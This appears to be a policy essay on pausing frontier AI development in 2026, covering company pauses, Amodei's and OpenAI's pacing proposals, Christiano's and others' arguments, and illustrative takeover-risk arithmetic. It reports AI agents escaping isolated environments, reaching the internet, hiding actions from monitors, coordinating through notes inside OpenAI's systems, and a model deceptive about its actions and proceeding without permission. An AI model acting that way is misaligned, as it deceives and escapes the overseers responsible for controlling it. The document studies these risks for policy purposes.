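OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the summer pause. The company resumed work one piece at a time, with stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring. It estimated that monitoring alone used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the inference being monitored. That is a large overhead, though possibly small compared with the harm from another attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a smaller pause in August, when the company halted external hacking tests and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

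In September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training and internal inference resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, sometimes through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

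On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

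OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and too willing to go ahead without permission. OpenAI still hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. Cancelling a release keeps the model from customers, but the company may still use it internally.

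Anthropic's November delay moved the start of pre-training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, set up highly restricted computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also limited internal use of one model during testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

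Most of these pauses stopped companies from building stronger models but left existing ones running. That makes sense if only superintelligence is dangerous. If existing human-level copies could take over, a pause would also have to limit what those copies do. OpenAI's 11 days in September came closest to this.

### Waiting periods and limits on capability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier AI, and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. The plan builds on his September essay, which asked companies to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and then asked democratic governments and companies, and eventually other countries, to coordinate.

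According to Mathur, companies would have to assess risks before they trained a frontier model or started using it internally, and regulators could block either step. These rules would apply early enough to matter for human-level AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from two members of the US Congress, would set rules for reporting the risks of internal use and create a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. He warns that much of the bill isn't very binding.

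Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. A fixed wait lengthens each cycle by a larger proportion as AI development gets faster. If a generation takes 90 days to build, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 16% longer, and a 60-day wait makes it 67% longer. If AI help cuts the building time to 30 days, a 60-day wait triples the length of the cycle. With a 60-day wait, a company could complete at most about six generations a year, no matter how fast its AI worked.

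This assumes that companies build one generation after another and can't avoid the rule by making each jump larger. The wait also does little about copies already running. Two weeks may also be too short to find a fault. After the first agent left a note for others in May, OpenAI took 68 days to discover agents working inside its own systems. Better monitoring should shorten that, but 60 days still looks much more realistic than 14.

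OpenAI made a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want common standards to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. OpenAI suggests basing the first limit mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if they no longer understood what it was doing.

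If human-level AI could take over, limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities could start too high. As the measure for these limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running or what they have access to. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

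### The case for slowing down now

Christiano wants companies to slow down before they need to. According to Patel's summary of their interview, he thinks companies should pause algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in the methods for building AI, until they can protect their weights and research secrets. If a company builds a very dangerous model and then holds it back, somebody may steal it during the delay. The company would then be racing a thief who may be less careful, and stopping would be dangerous even if its own models were going wrong.

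As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a state steals a model the company is holding back. Over a six-month pause, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. If better security cuts the monthly chance to 0.5%, the six-month chance falls to about 3%. A company that improves its security before building the dangerous model can therefore pause later with little risk of theft. If it builds the model first, it has to improve its security while thieves are already trying to steal the model.

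This argument is stronger if human-level AI could take over. A stolen human-level model would mainly help the thief catch up if only superintelligence could take over. But if human-level copies could do it, the thief would already have a dangerous model and could run as many copies as its chips allowed, without the developer's monitoring. In that case, security has to be good enough to prevent theft before human-level AI exists.

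The argument is convincing about priorities but less convincing about a full pause. A company can improve its security while continuing other research, as OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to do. The best reason to pause anyway is that new methods keep making the target more valuable and may produce the dangerous model before the defences are ready. The 18,000 issues at Anthropic suggest how much work remains. If protecting weights from a determined state takes several years, Christiano's pause would be very long.

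*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives a reason to slow down besides theft. Christiano wants companies to slow down until they also have the governance and risk management to stop later.

Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, also thinks governments should slow AI development now. He expects the nature of alignment to change once models become better than their human supervisors. Until then, people can usually judge and correct a model's work, but afterwards models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. He thinks the companies' methods might keep working after this change, but nobody has strong evidence that they will.

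Irving isn't very worried about the economic cost of a pause, because people have barely begun to learn how to use existing models. That is a good reply as long as those models are safe in large numbers. If a pause began after human-level AI arrived, companies could use it to give copies of the AI access to banks, factories and power grids, which would bring the danger closer.

Amodei came to favour a slowdown more recently. He rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to take enough time to align and secure each model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thinks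 even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within 6–12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

### The case for saving the time

Amodei's argument about 2023 could also support waiting a little longer to slow down. If extra time became more useful as models grew more like the dangerous ones, it may be even more useful just before the danger threshold. AI could also do more of the safety research by then. Public support for a slowdown is limited, so using it up early could be a serious mistake.

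Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which fits his doubts that software improvements will cause a rapid jump in AI ability. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. The subtitle of Patel's interview with them quotes the discussion: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that began before people understood the danger might end as soon as it became expensive. But Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast.

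Waiting to slow down risks being unable to do so in time. Suppose a month of slowdown just before the threshold is worth three months of slowdown now. Waiting is then better than a month of slowdown now only if the chance of getting the later slowdown is more than one in three. People would have to recognise that the threshold is close, agree to slow down, and keep the model from being stolen. If each of these has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.7³, or about 34%, which makes the two options almost equal.

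It may be better to slow down for a while now and save the rest for later. Suppose society will accept twelve months of slowdown in total, and a month later on is worth three now but has only a 34% chance of happening. Taking all twelve months now is worth 12 present months, and saving them all is worth 12 × 3 × 0.34, also about 12. If slowing down for three months now improved security and governance enough to raise the chance of a later slowdown to 60%, the combination would be worth 3 + 9 × 3 × 0.6, or about 19. Christiano's argument seems strongest when the main benefit of slowing down now is that it makes it possible to stop later. But this depends on companies using the early months to improve security and governance, rather than to quietly prepare the next training run.

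Some people want to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research across all companies (full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also support preparation in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They consider it very uncertain whether automated AI research will prove dangerous enough to justify a slowdown.

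Fist, Khan and colleagues' follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggests that governments first decide what level of automated research would be dangerous. If companies crossed it, governments would give them incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Little would be lost by preparing for this if the worries turned out to be wrong. The plan would be less useful if preparing took two years and AI reached the danger threshold in one, so this approach also has a deadline.

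### Rivals and those who reject a slowdown

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic's six weeks put it at some disadvantage, since Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Common rules would spread the burden among companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind.

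Competition with China is harder to deal with. Amodei puts the American lead at 6–12 months and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A slowdown by American companies alone could use up that lead in less than a year. Fist and colleagues therefore want to extend the lead, partly so that American companies can use some of it to work on safety. Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up during a pause, and that theft of model weights, which could erase a year's lead in a day, could matter much more.

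Neither government has embraced the idea. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China called Amodei's first essay a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* accused him of trying to shut China out of decisions about AI. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but that is far short of an agreement to slow down. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the US should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty.

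If human-level AI could take over, the country that won the race to build it would also be the first whose own copies could escape its control, so both governments would have a selfish reason to be careful. But a government that doubts the danger will see only the advantage of being first, and if its doubts are correct, a cautious rival would lose its lead without becoming any safer. A careful country would also gain little safety if the other ran a hundred million badly aligned copies.

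Other objections have little to do with China. Guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how an eighteen-month pause would delay cancer cures, and whether product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, could replace a pause. Some patients would die waiting for treatments that faster AI might have found. Liability could make companies more careful about ordinary accidents, but it would be no use after a successful takeover, when no court could make the AI systems pay. Another participant, Nathan Lambert, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to a pause.

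In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate". He objects that the company is racing to superintelligence to influence how others get there, which encourages them to race too.

### Where to place the pause

The human-level premise can reverse the choice between an early pause and a late one. Suppose again that takeoff lasts eighteen months, AI reaches the danger threshold at the start, and the chance of takeover is 4% per year after that. Superintelligence adds a further 20% risk if nobody pauses. A one-year pause that starts three months before superintelligence cuts this further risk to 10%, because AI can help a lot by then. A one-year pause before the threshold cuts the further risk only to 14%, but it also halves the yearly risk to 2% by giving people time to improve defences.

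| Plan | Risk before superintelligence | Risk at superintelligence | Total | Total if only superintelligence could take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5.9% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Late pause | 9.7% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Early pause | 3.0% | 14% | 17% | 14% |

If only superintelligence could take over, the late pause is clearly better. If human-level AI could too, the early pause is slightly better, because the late one adds a year in which dangerous copies keep working. Stopping those copies as well would avoid the extra risk, but it would also remove the AI labour that made the late year so useful. If the risk at superintelligence rose to 14% as a result, the total risk would again be about 19%.

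These numbers are all invented, and a small change could reverse the order again. For example, if the yearly danger from human-level AI were 1% and an early pause halved it, the late pause would be better. Someone unsure whether human-level AI could take over could reasonably plan for two shorter pauses, one before companies run many copies of human-level AI and another before they build anything much more capable.

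The early pause needs a trigger somewhat below human level, because nobody will know exactly where the threshold is. Anthropic's old trigger, full automation of an entry-level researcher's job, would be a sensible candidate. OpenAI already claims to have an automated research intern, though one that still needs frequent help. If companies chose that trigger today, they might have to act on it very soon.
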